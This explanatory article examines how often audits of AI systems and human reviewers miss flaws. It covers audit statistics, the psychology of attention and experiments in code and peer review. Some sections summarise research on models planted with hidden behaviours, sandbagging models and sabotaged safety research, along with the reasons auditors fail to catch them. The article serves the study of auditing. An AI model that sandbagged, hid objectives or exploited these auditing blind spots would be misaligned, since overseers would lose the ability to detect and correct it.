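# How well audits find flaws in AI systems, and the limits of reviewer attention

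## What is an AI audit, and how can anyone know what it missed?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system or its output that ends in a judgment about whether it has flaws. A flaw is any property the auditor is looking for, whether accidental or deliberate, such as a hiring tool's lower scores for women, a chatbot's flattery of its users, or a bug in code. Auditors include the system's own developers, outside firms, public bodies, academic researchers and other AI systems. How far anyone should rely on an audit's result depends on how often auditors notice flaws that are there. This rate is hard to establish because overlooked flaws don't appear in the auditor's report.

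Two public bodies in New York reviewed the same set of bias audits and found very different numbers of potential problems. The city's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers who use automated tools to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion to have an independent auditor check the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and to post a summary online. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and identified one instance of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same set for an audit of the department's enforcement, published in December 2025, and identified at least 17 potential instances. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports these counts and adds that the department's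 reviewers had used neither their own enforcement workbook nor the help available from the city's technology office. The 17 concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for a consultancy that advises employers on such audits.

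The Comptroller's 17 cases were only potential violations. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to investigate all of the cases fully, so nobody has settled how many were actual violations. If all of them were, the city's review caught at most one in 17, about 6%. If only a few were, the Comptroller's staff raised many false alarms. Neither review shows how many violations both sets of officials missed.

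### What auditors examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party checks whether an organisation's claims are accurate or whether it meets the relevant standards. An auditor may study a model's behaviour by sending it inputs and reading its outputs (black-box access), or may also inspect the computations inside it (white-box access). Other audits examine the model's training data, the code it wrote, or the research it carried out. Brundage and colleagues would add governance records and interviews with staff, since a model can do harm inside a company even if it is never released.

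Who conducts an audit also varies. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test some models before release and have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Most outside assessors, however, work from public information and publicly available products. For a single piece of work, such as one code change, the assessor is usually called a reviewer rather than an auditor, and is now often an AI model.

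### Three places to lose a flaw

An audit can miss a flaw because the auditor never looks at it, looks but does not recognise it, or recognises it but does not report it. These three categories come from radiology. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* recounts a study in which Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the clinician's eyes never landed on the nodule. In 25%, they landed on it briefly and moved on. In the remaining 45%, the clinician looked at the nodule for a long time, or returned to it, but did not mark it as abnormal. A long look is only indirect evidence that the clinician partly recognised the nodule, but other studies have found similar proportions.

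AI audits can miss a large share of flaws because no one examines the parts of a system, or the whole systems, that contain them. New York City relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026), so auditors will not examine a tool that an agency leaves off its list. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department that handles such complaints. Size alone can also cause auditors to miss flaws. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents, AI systems that read and run code on their own, to audit entire software repositories, and the agents found under 1% of the known bugs. Splitting each repository into small sets of files, with a separate session for each, raised that share roughly tenfold.

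An auditor can see evidence of a flaw and still not recognise it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an auditing agent (an AI system that plans and runs parts of an audit by itself) various tools for investigating models with planted behaviours. Some tools returned good evidence of the behaviour, but the agent still failed to identify it, either because it could not distinguish the evidence from noise or because it never used the evidence to form a hypothesis. The same problem probably affected the city's review of the 32 companies, since its reviewers had the same postings to examine as the Comptroller's staff.

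A flaw that an auditor notices may still not reach the audit's readers, either because the auditor doubts the finding or because the developer limits what is reported. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 90-minute audits of research records, people often wrote down the correct diagnosis but gave it little credence. Even when auditors are confident, developers who grant access to non-public information can substantially influence the scope of an assessment and what its readers see, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

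### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

Two numbers describe how well an auditor separates flawed items from sound ones. The hit rate is the share of flaws, or of flawed systems, that the auditor catches; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the auditor flags. Either number is of little use alone, since an auditor who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%.

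The chance that a flagged item is actually flawed also depends on the base rate, the share of audited items that are flawed. Suppose 10 items in 1,000 are flawed, and the auditor has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Sound | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The auditor flags 107 items, and only 8 of them, about 7%, are flawed. There are 99 sound items for every flawed one, so even a modest rate of error on the sound items produces far more false alarms than hits. In general, with base rate *b*, hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the flawed share of the flagged items is *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If half of the 1,000 items were flawed, the same auditor would be right in 400 of 450 flags, or 89%. At the original base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about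 0.8% for half the flags to be right.

False alarms matter as well as missed bugs when choosing a reviewer. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models on 114 hardware designs, each in a correct and a buggy version. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the buggy versions, and Claude Haiku 5.5, without extended thinking, missed 3.5%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct versions, compared with 1.8% for Haiku. If those rates held for 1,000 designs of which 10 were buggy, an engineer using GPT-4.1 would have about 590 flagged designs to check, and one using Haiku would have about 27. Either set would include nearly all of the 10 buggy designs.

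Auditors often give a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. Someone then has to choose the score above which an item counts as flagged, and lowering that threshold catches more flawed items but also raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed item gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one. For example, if two flawed systems score 70 and 40 and two sound ones score 50 and 20, the flawed system scores higher in three of the four possible flawed-sound pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

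AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing auditors, but an auditor with a respectable AUROC can still raise flags that are nearly all false when flaws are rare. The auditors in the research-sabotage study had an AUROC of 0.59, and Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of projects were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the audits that raised a flag would be of sabotaged projects.

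### Why misses leave no record

Calculating an audit's hit rate requires knowing how many flaws the system had. An ordinary audit record contains only the flaws that somebody found, so a report with ten findings would look the same whether the system had ten flaws or a thousand.

One way to estimate what an audit missed is to wait and see which flaws people find later. Paina and colleagues collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 software repositories on 1 January 2025 and that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then ran AI agents on the old versions, and the best configuration found 20.8% of those bugs. The list is far from complete, because it includes only bugs that people noticed and fixed in that period. When a panel of AI judges checked a sample of the findings that matched nothing on the list, it confirmed 84% of them as real bugs. From the pace of repairs, Paina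 and colleagues estimate that the maintainers would fix between 7,200 and 9,400 of the original bugs within ten years. The 20.8% therefore measures how well the agents' findings match the bugs the maintainers fixed first, and the share of all bugs that the agents found remains unknown.

The other way is to plant flaws on purpose, called seeded flaws, and measure the share of auditors who find them. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 test models (researchers often say "model organisms"), each with one of 14 known behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. An auditing agent then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. An attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. When it could only chat with the models, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Ten guesses is a generous allowance, though, and because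 all 56 models had a planted behaviour, the study could not measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model without one.

An auditing game comes closer to real conditions. One team prepares systems with known flaws, and another team, not told what they are, tries to find them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes games in which a red team of three or four people prepared five models. Some were sandbagging, which means performing below their true ability on a test, and the others were sound. A blue team of the same size had a fixed amount of time to identify the sandbagging models, with 160 person-hours for the first phase of the main game. To win, it had to put its confidence that a model was sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagging model and at 50% or less for every sound one, and support each accusation with evidence that a referee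 found legible. An earlier game by Marks and colleagues (2025), in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model, included no sound models. These games take a lot of work, and the samples are small. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate hit rates from ten models and a single blue team.

### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

A hit rate on seeded flaws carries over to real audits only if the seeded flaws are about as hard to find as those that arise naturally. Software engineers have reason to doubt that they are. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of altered inputs, for more than 80 years of computing time. Together, the fuzzers found most of the injected bugs but none of the 50 natural bugs in the same collection of programs. The injected bugs tended to be close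 to the code the fuzzers reached most easily.

AI reviewers also miss more accidental bugs than planted ones, though the gap is smaller. On 42 hardware designs, Mahmud compared bugs planted by a mechanical one-step change with bugs that AI code generators had produced by accident. Across 12 models, reviewers missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 accidental ones, so a test on planted bugs alone would have understated the miss rate for accidental bugs by a factor of about three. The false alarm rate barely changed. Mahmud suggests that a mechanical change leaves one visibly odd symbol, whereas an accidental bug is in code that a model wrote to look right.

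Models with planted traits may also be too easy to audit for anyone who can inspect their internal activity. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training a model on one narrow topic leaves traces in that activity, which an auditor can read by comparing the model before and after training, even on unrelated text. An AI agent with access to these traces identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the model. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect, so the problem may be how researchers usually build test models rather than planting traits in general.

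Tests with planted flaws could also understate how well auditors find flaws that emerge by accident. Taylor and colleagues note that a red team that trains a model to fool auditors may produce a flaw that is harder to detect than an accidental one. They leave open whether a model that developed its own reasons for sandbagging would be easier or harder to catch than theirs.

The answer key can be wrong even when a flaw is natural. In six of the 120 pairs of designs Mahmud began with, the supposedly buggy version worked correctly and had failed its test only because of a quirk in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of all the apparent misses.

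Comparisons between audit methods, like the rates themselves, may not carry over from planted flaws to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the same 14 behaviours by two kinds of training, one on documents describing the behaviour and the other on conversations demonstrating it. The models trained on documents were much easier to audit, and tools that helped the agent with these models often made it do worse on the harder ones.

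## Why do careful reviewers overlook flaws in front of them?

A reviewer can read the right file carefully and still miss the flaw in it, just as the clinicians searching chest X-rays had often looked at the nodules they missed. Most research on such misses concerns visual search, in which people search crowded images for a target such as a tumour or a weapon. Checking an AI system's code or conversations takes more reasoning than spotting a shape, so the findings may not fully apply. Two experiments with programmers test reviewers more directly, one of them using code from an AI agent.

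### Looking for one thing and missing another

People concentrating on one task often fail to notice a conspicuous but unrelated object, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the most famous demonstration, people keeping track of a ball game failed to notice an actor in a gorilla suit walk through the middle of it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) gave 24 radiologists stacks of chest scans to search for lung nodules, and placed an image of a gorilla across five slices of one stack. Only four reported it. Wolfe (2016) points out in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that they were looking for something small, round and white, while the gorilla was big, irregular and black.

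Expertise can make this kind of miss more likely. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint, and professional analysts missed the large version more often than novices did. The researchers attribute this to skill, since analysts learn to filter out whatever doesn't help them match two prints. Missing the gorilla did no harm, but radiologists are supposed to report problems they weren't looking for, such as a broken rib on a cancer scan. Some of the radiology experiments in the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* used unexpected findings of this kind, such as a large breast mass.

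People also miss more when the target is loosely defined. When volunteers search both for specific objects, such as one particular rabbit, and for broad categories, such as furniture, they miss the categories far more often. An auditor told to check a chatbot for gender bias "and anything else of concern" will probably do worse on the second part.

### When flaws are rare

In the low-prevalence effect, people miss a target more often when it is rare, even if it is no harder to see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Tools appeared in half of the images in one condition and in only 1–2% in the other. When tools were rare, the volunteers missed a significantly larger share of them and also raised fewer false alarms.

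The drop in false alarms suggests that the volunteers had started to demand stronger evidence before flagging anything, although nobody had told them to. Wolfe considers this shift an important part of the effect, though not all of it, and reports that it reverses when targets become very common. People may also give up on each image sooner when they expect to find nothing.

The effect also appears among professionals at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's ordinary workload over many months. In North American screening, only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the test cancers during this routine work, but only 12% when they read the same 100 cases as a set, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The researchers had picked fairly subtle cancers, so 30% is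 not the hospital's usual miss rate. The comparison is still informative because the images were identical and only the cases read alongside them differed.

Some experiments have found a weaker effect or none. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that many misses are hasty responses, which people correct if they can go back. In later experiments with realistic luggage X-rays, however, letting people correct their last answer did not remove the effect.

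Flaws in AI systems may be common overall even if each kind is very rare. Data from Airport Scanner, a mobile game with about 200 million recorded searches, suggest that reviewers could miss many of the rare kinds. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, as the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

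Trying harder does not seem to help people much in spotting rare targets. Wolfe writes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list other remedies that failed, including filming the searchers, making them wait before answering, and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. They instead added displays with known targets and revealed each target after the searcher answered. Among 102 students looking for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays, this raised the hit rate on the real targets without adding false alarms. Further experiments showed that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the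 real ones. Seeding an audit with known bugs might therefore keep reviewers alert to similar bugs but do little to help them find other kinds.

An experimenter who plants a flaw in half of the items saves a great deal of reviewing time, but the reviewers probably find a larger share of the flaws than they would at work, where flaws are rarer.

### Stopping after the first find

Radiologists have known since the 1960s that finding one abnormality makes a second one in the same image easier to miss. They named this "satisfaction of search" because they thought the searcher was satisfied by the first find and stopped looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reports that such misses can account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiological error.

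The newest test of the theory, *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026), supports it. The study asked 60 members of the public to find ghostly faces in photographs of forests, at an average of no more than 30 seconds per picture. Some pictures contained an easy face, some a faint one, and some both. Participants found 58.3% of the faint faces when the picture had no other face, and 48.1% when the same picture also contained an easy one. When they missed the faint face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if they had found nothing and 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy face. Those who tended to search longer after a first find also found more of the faint faces. Eighteen radiologists showed a similar drop, from 68.5% to 50.0%, though that is a small group.

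Earlier studies also suggest other causes. In one, radiologists spent as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one, and still missed more. In another, radiologists had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed, which is hard to explain if they had just stopped searching. Adamo and colleagues describe two further theories. Finding one abnormality may prime people to look for similar ones, or it may use up attention and memory they need to find the second.

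Part of the effect may also come from how researchers calculate it. They often count only trials where someone found the easy target first. This leaves out trials where the faint target was noticeable enough to be found first, so the faint targets that remain are harder than average. When Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) corrected for this in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, the effect in two of their own data sets was no longer significant. Hollingworth and colleagues applied the same correction and still found a gap, with a hit rate of 46.2% compared with the 55.4% expected by chance.

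The little evidence available on code review does not show that reviewers stop looking after finding one defect. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) gave 106 developers a code change with two unrelated defects. Of the 52 who found one of the defects, 26 also found the other. Of the 54 who missed it, 24 found the other. Finding one defect made no measurable difference to finding the other. This may be because code reviewers expect to leave several comments, whereas someone screening an X-ray has an answer once they find one abnormality.

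### Checking an AI agent's code

Programmers who use AI agents spend much of their time checking code they did not write. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines how well they do it. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks in which a coding agent wrote a function to meet a list of requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could submit it.

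The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks and visibly failed the checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants resolved 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the finished code met every requirement, and they gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 misses. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when participants had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not, so these reviewers' confidence would have been a poor way to find the bad code.

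Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time went to repairing the defect, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped participants find the ones they missed. Participants who resolved defects also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), which is consistent with careful reading, although the logs don't record what anyone was thinking.

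Hardly anyone skipped checking altogether. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the required checks, but often the extra work could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent had to total a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would, since the total should come to zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got, and their counts account for all 43 misses:

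| How far the participant got | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

The last four noticed the flaw, so participants noticed 32 of the 71 defects (45%), somewhat more than they resolved.

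A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a task in which the code had failed the checks, participants resolved 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and two more successes would have raised it from 9% to 27%. The tasks also differed between the two groups. The gap remained statistically significant after adjusting for task difficulty, but Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

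The 39% is hard to generalize from because results varied widely between tasks. Participants resolved 9 of 12 defects in the refund task but only 1 of 12 in a timetable task, where the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. With a different set of six defects, the overall rate could easily have been 20% or 60%. The tasks were also short, and two-thirds of them began with faulty code. If the low-prevalence effect applies to programmers, they would do worse with an agent that seldom makes mistakes.

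### Later files get less attention

Attention can also fade during a long review. Psychologists call the ability to sustain attention vigilance. The classic experiments on its decline had people watch for brief signals, which they could miss if their minds wandered. Wolfe notes that a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A page of code does too. A short lapse therefore does less harm in a review than in those experiments, so we can't assume their results apply to reviewers.

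The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, even though their physical arousal, measured by smartwatch, declined gradually over the session. Between the rounds they saw how their first three solutions had scored, and this feedback may have outweighed any fatigue.

Within a single review, though, later files seem to get less attention. Fregnan and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 138 Java projects on GitHub. Reviewers had commented on 26,685 of them. Files later in the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the change, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how much scrutiny it gets. Comments are only a rough guide to scrutiny, and these data cannot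 show whether reviewers missed more bugs in the later files.

An experiment with 106 developers tested whether a file's position in a code review affects whether reviewers find a defect in it. The code change had five files of similar length, with one defect in the first file and another in the last, and the researchers swapped those two files for about half of the participants. One defect was an unhandled corner case. The documentation promised a 10% discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the code left out level 2. When the file containing this defect came first, 34 of 56 developers (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The odds of finding it (finders divided by non-finders) fell from 1.55 (34/22) to 0.56 (18/32), a drop of 64%.

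The other defect was a missing "break" statement, which made the program run on into the next case and charge the wrong shipping cost. Developers found it 26 times out of 50 when its file came first and 24 times out of 56 when it came last, a difference small enough to be chance. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that a tired reader can still recognise the missing statement because it is a familiar pattern, whereas finding the corner case requires comparing the code with its documentation. This is plausible, but an experiment with only one defect of each type cannot confirm it.

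Participants kept the first file on screen for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09. Yet when asked afterwards, more than 70% denied that a defect's position had affected whether they found it. Reviewers who are unaware of this effect are unlikely to correct for it, for example by starting some reviews from the bottom of the list. The low hit rate of agents auditing whole repositories suggests that AI reviewers also have trouble with long inputs.

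### Lack of attention or lack of knowledge?

A reviewer who misses a flaw through a lapse of attention may catch it on a second reading, but one who does not know that it is a flaw will probably miss it again. In principle, showing people the same material twice can therefore help to separate the two kinds of miss. If a reviewer overlooks a flaw 10% of the time purely through random lapses, they will miss it on both of two independent readings only 1% of the time.

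Visual search experiments have found both random and repeated misses. In *Error-prone states in visual search*, Wolfe and Choi (2025) report that people looking for a T among Ls miss 5% to 10% of clearly visible targets. They found these errors to be largely random, so missing a target once does little to predict whether a person will miss it again. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people missed twice on 4.8% of one set of displays, about the rate expected by chance, but on 17.8% of another set. A repeated miss does not by itself prove ignorance, since people can also miss a target twice because they do not expect it.

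The evidence for code is less direct. One developer who missed the discount error told Fregnan and colleagues, "I didn't read the JavaDoc carefully enough", referring to the documentation in the file. That is a lapse of attention, and it fits with the effect of file order, which changes how much attention a file gets but not what the reviewer knows. Another developer, who had made the same mistake before, found the missing "break" out of habit.

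In *Looks Fine to Me*, skill clearly mattered. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. But knowledge of Python cannot explain why the same people did so much better in the second round, later in the same session. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but their checks more often addressed a specific requirement, and they understood the results better. One participant said they suspected a trap after failing a task that had seemed to go well. The programmers must therefore have been capable of resolving some of the defects they missed in the first round, though they may also have learned from that round what sort of defect to expect.

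The 23 misses that followed only general checks are the hardest to classify. A participant who reran the supplied example may not have thought of testing a refund, or may have thought it unnecessary. A reminder to check each requirement could help in the second case, and perhaps in the first. It would help less with the five participants who misread evidence of the defect on their screens, since they needed to understand better what the code should have produced. One way to tell whether reviewers lack attention or knowledge is to name the type of flaw in advance and see whether similar reviewers then find it. An experiment on security reviews did this.

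## Do instructions, checklists and training help reviewers notice more?

Telling reviewers in advance what type of flaw to look for can make them several times more likely to find it. Checklists have had mixed results, and short training courses have helped only slightly. These findings come from experiments in code review, medical journals and financial auditing, so they apply to audits of AI systems only where the work is similar.

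### Naming the type of flaw

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review 160 lines of Java code that registered new website users. Most (71%) had at least three years of professional experience as developers. The researchers had planted two vulnerabilities, or weaknesses an attacker could exploit. After a database error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old scrambling method that attackers can break quickly.

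Each reviewer was randomly assigned one of four sets of instructions. One group was asked only to review the code. A second was told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups received the same security instruction and a checklist, which had 22 questions for one group and seven for the other.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
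|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Security instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Security instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints the last percentage as 61%, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

In the study by Braz and colleagues, each reviewer had two chances to find a vulnerability. The 33 uninstructed reviewers found one in 8 of 66 chances (12%), and the 117 instructed reviewers in 127 of 234 (54%), about 4.5 times the rate. Braz and colleagues write that the instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds rose from 0.14 (8 finds to 58 misses) to 1.19 (127 to 107), a ratio of 8.6.

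Even so, one sentence about security raised the share of reviewers who found the password in the log from 3% to 46%. The groups were formed at random, so they should have had about the same knowledge. This suggests that roughly 43 in every 100 reviewers knew enough to find the password but would have missed it in an ordinary review through inattention. Uninstructed reviewers who missed it gave explanations consistent with this, most often saying that they had been concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code.

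The instruction helped less when reviewers lacked the relevant knowledge. Most of those who were told to look for security problems but still missed MD5 said they didn't know enough. One reviewer with a checklist had noticed MD5 but thought it was a good choice. These explanations are weak evidence because people gave them after seeing the answers, but a reminder seems unlikely to help someone who believes the flawed method is sound.

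Instructions can make a similar difference when programmers write code. Braz and colleagues describe studies by Naiakshina and colleagues in which 40 computer science students built a system for storing passwords. None of the students whose task description left out security stored the passwords securely, while 12 of those asked for a secure solution achieved some level of security.

The hit rate may also have jumped because reviewers who heard that the researchers were interested in security concluded that the code had a security problem, and people find more targets when they expect them. In that case, the same sentence would probably be somewhat less effective at the top of every review in a company, because most of the code would be sound.

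The experiment also could not show whether the extra attention to security made reviewers miss other defects or raise more false alarms. The researchers had tried to remove every other defect from the code, and the paper gives no count of false alarms. Reviewers who focus on security seem likely to miss some other defects, since people often overlook things they are not looking for.

### When a checklist adds something

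The conditions in this experiment favoured the checklists. Braz and colleagues cut a 78-item list from OWASP, which publishes guidance on web security, to 22 items that suited the type of application. The seven-item version contained only questions that applied to this code. Both versions had items pointing to the two planted vulnerabilities. Reviewers had to answer each question, and the software warned them about any they had skipped.

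Reviewers with a checklist found 83 of 152 vulnerabilities (55%), and those with only the instruction found 44 of 82 (54%). With only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of ten percentage points, so it does not prove that the checklists were useless. Some reviewers said the checklist helped them find a vulnerability. One of them had overlooked a logged password and went back to check after reading the item on logging. Others had already found the problem when they reached the relevant item, or read the checklist only after finishing the review.

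The comparison was also a demanding test of the checklist, because everyone who had one had already been told to look for security problems. A checklist given without that instruction might have helped a good deal, since all of its questions concern security, but Braz and colleagues did not try this.

Medical journals have tested checklists against ordinary practice, with conflicting results. Before publishing a paper, a journal sends it to peer reviewers, researchers in the field who look for problems and advise the editor. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive a treatment. Many journals endorse CONSORT, a list of the information that every report of such a trial should contain.

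*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two experiments with journals including *The BMJ* and *PLOS ONE*. For half of the manuscripts, the editorial office emailed reviewers short descriptions of ten important and often neglected items and asked them to check that the manuscript covered each one. The reminder made no clear difference. In 243 published trial reports, authors had adequately covered 69.3% of the items when reviewers got the email and 66.6% when they did not. In 178 published plans for future trials, the figures were 46.1% and 45.6%.

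A much more demanding checklist gave a very different result. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, tested COBPeer, an online tool that covers eight parts of CONSORT and also checks whether the authors changed the main outcome they originally registered. The tool breaks each part into specific points, which the user has to mark as reported or not. The 119 people who used it had never reviewed a randomised trial. They first completed a training module, where they practised on extracts from published papers and received an explanation of each answer, and then each assessed one manuscript.

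The nine checks on each of 119 manuscripts produced 1,071 items, of which pairs of experts had judged 421 inadequate and 650 sound. The novices caught 352 of the 421 flaws (84%). The journals' own reviewers, an average of 2.5 per manuscript, had commented on 80 (19%). But the novices also flagged 241 of the sound items (37%), compared with 131 (20%) for the journals' reviewers.

The tool therefore increased both hits and false alarms, but it increased hits far more. Of the items that novices flagged, 59% were inadequate, compared with 38% of those the journals' reviewers raised concerns about. Since 39% of all items were inadequate, the journals' reviewers did no better than picking items at random.

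The comparison was unfair, as Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge. The journals had not asked their reviewers to check these nine items, and those reviewers had the whole paper to judge. The novices had one narrow task, had just practised it and knew they were in a study. Participants were also not randomly assigned to the two groups. The 84% shows what beginners can do with a dedicated tool, but much of the gap may come from the novices having only this task to do.

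The two projects also measured success at different points. The emailed list could show an effect only if a reviewer read it, checked the manuscript and complained, and the authors then made the change. The COBPeer study counted a flaw as caught as soon as the user marked it. Some reviewers who got the email may therefore have noticed more than the published articles show. Still, a form that requires an answer to each question is much harder to ignore than an email. The form cannot fully explain the difference, because the developers in the security experiment also had one, although they were compared with people who already knew what to look for.

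### What training adds

In the 2000s, researchers at *The BMJ* ran an unusually large test of reviewer training. They inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three published reports of randomised trials. About 600 of the journal's reviewers agreed to take part. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of them. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022) reports that they found about one of the five minor errors.

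Reviewers' results varied widely around the averages. Nearly a quarter found one major error or none, according to the account of the experiment in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*. Reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, where the method of assigning patients favoured one treatment. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper had spotted this, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection. Reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

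These low numbers may understate what the reviewers could have found. All three papers were bad enough to reject, and a reviewer who has found two fatal errors has little reason to look for a third. An auditor asked to list every flaw would have to keep looking.

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compared reviewers who attended a one-day workshop, reviewers who received a self-teaching package in the post and reviewers who had no training. All three groups had already reviewed one paper before the training. On a second paper, two to three months after the training, the self-taught reviewers found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors, the workshop group found 2.96 and the untrained reviewers found 2.13. Training therefore helped reviewers find about one more error, but they still missed about two-thirds of them.

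On the third paper, about six months later, the trained groups found an average of 3.37 and 3.18 errors, and the untrained group found 2.71. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the reviewers' first results and the number of comparisons, but the benefit may not have disappeared. The trained groups' scores had not fallen, and the gap shrank from about 0.9 errors to about 0.6 because the untrained group's score rose. That group may have done better because the third paper's errors were easier or because reviewing two flawed papers had taught them something.

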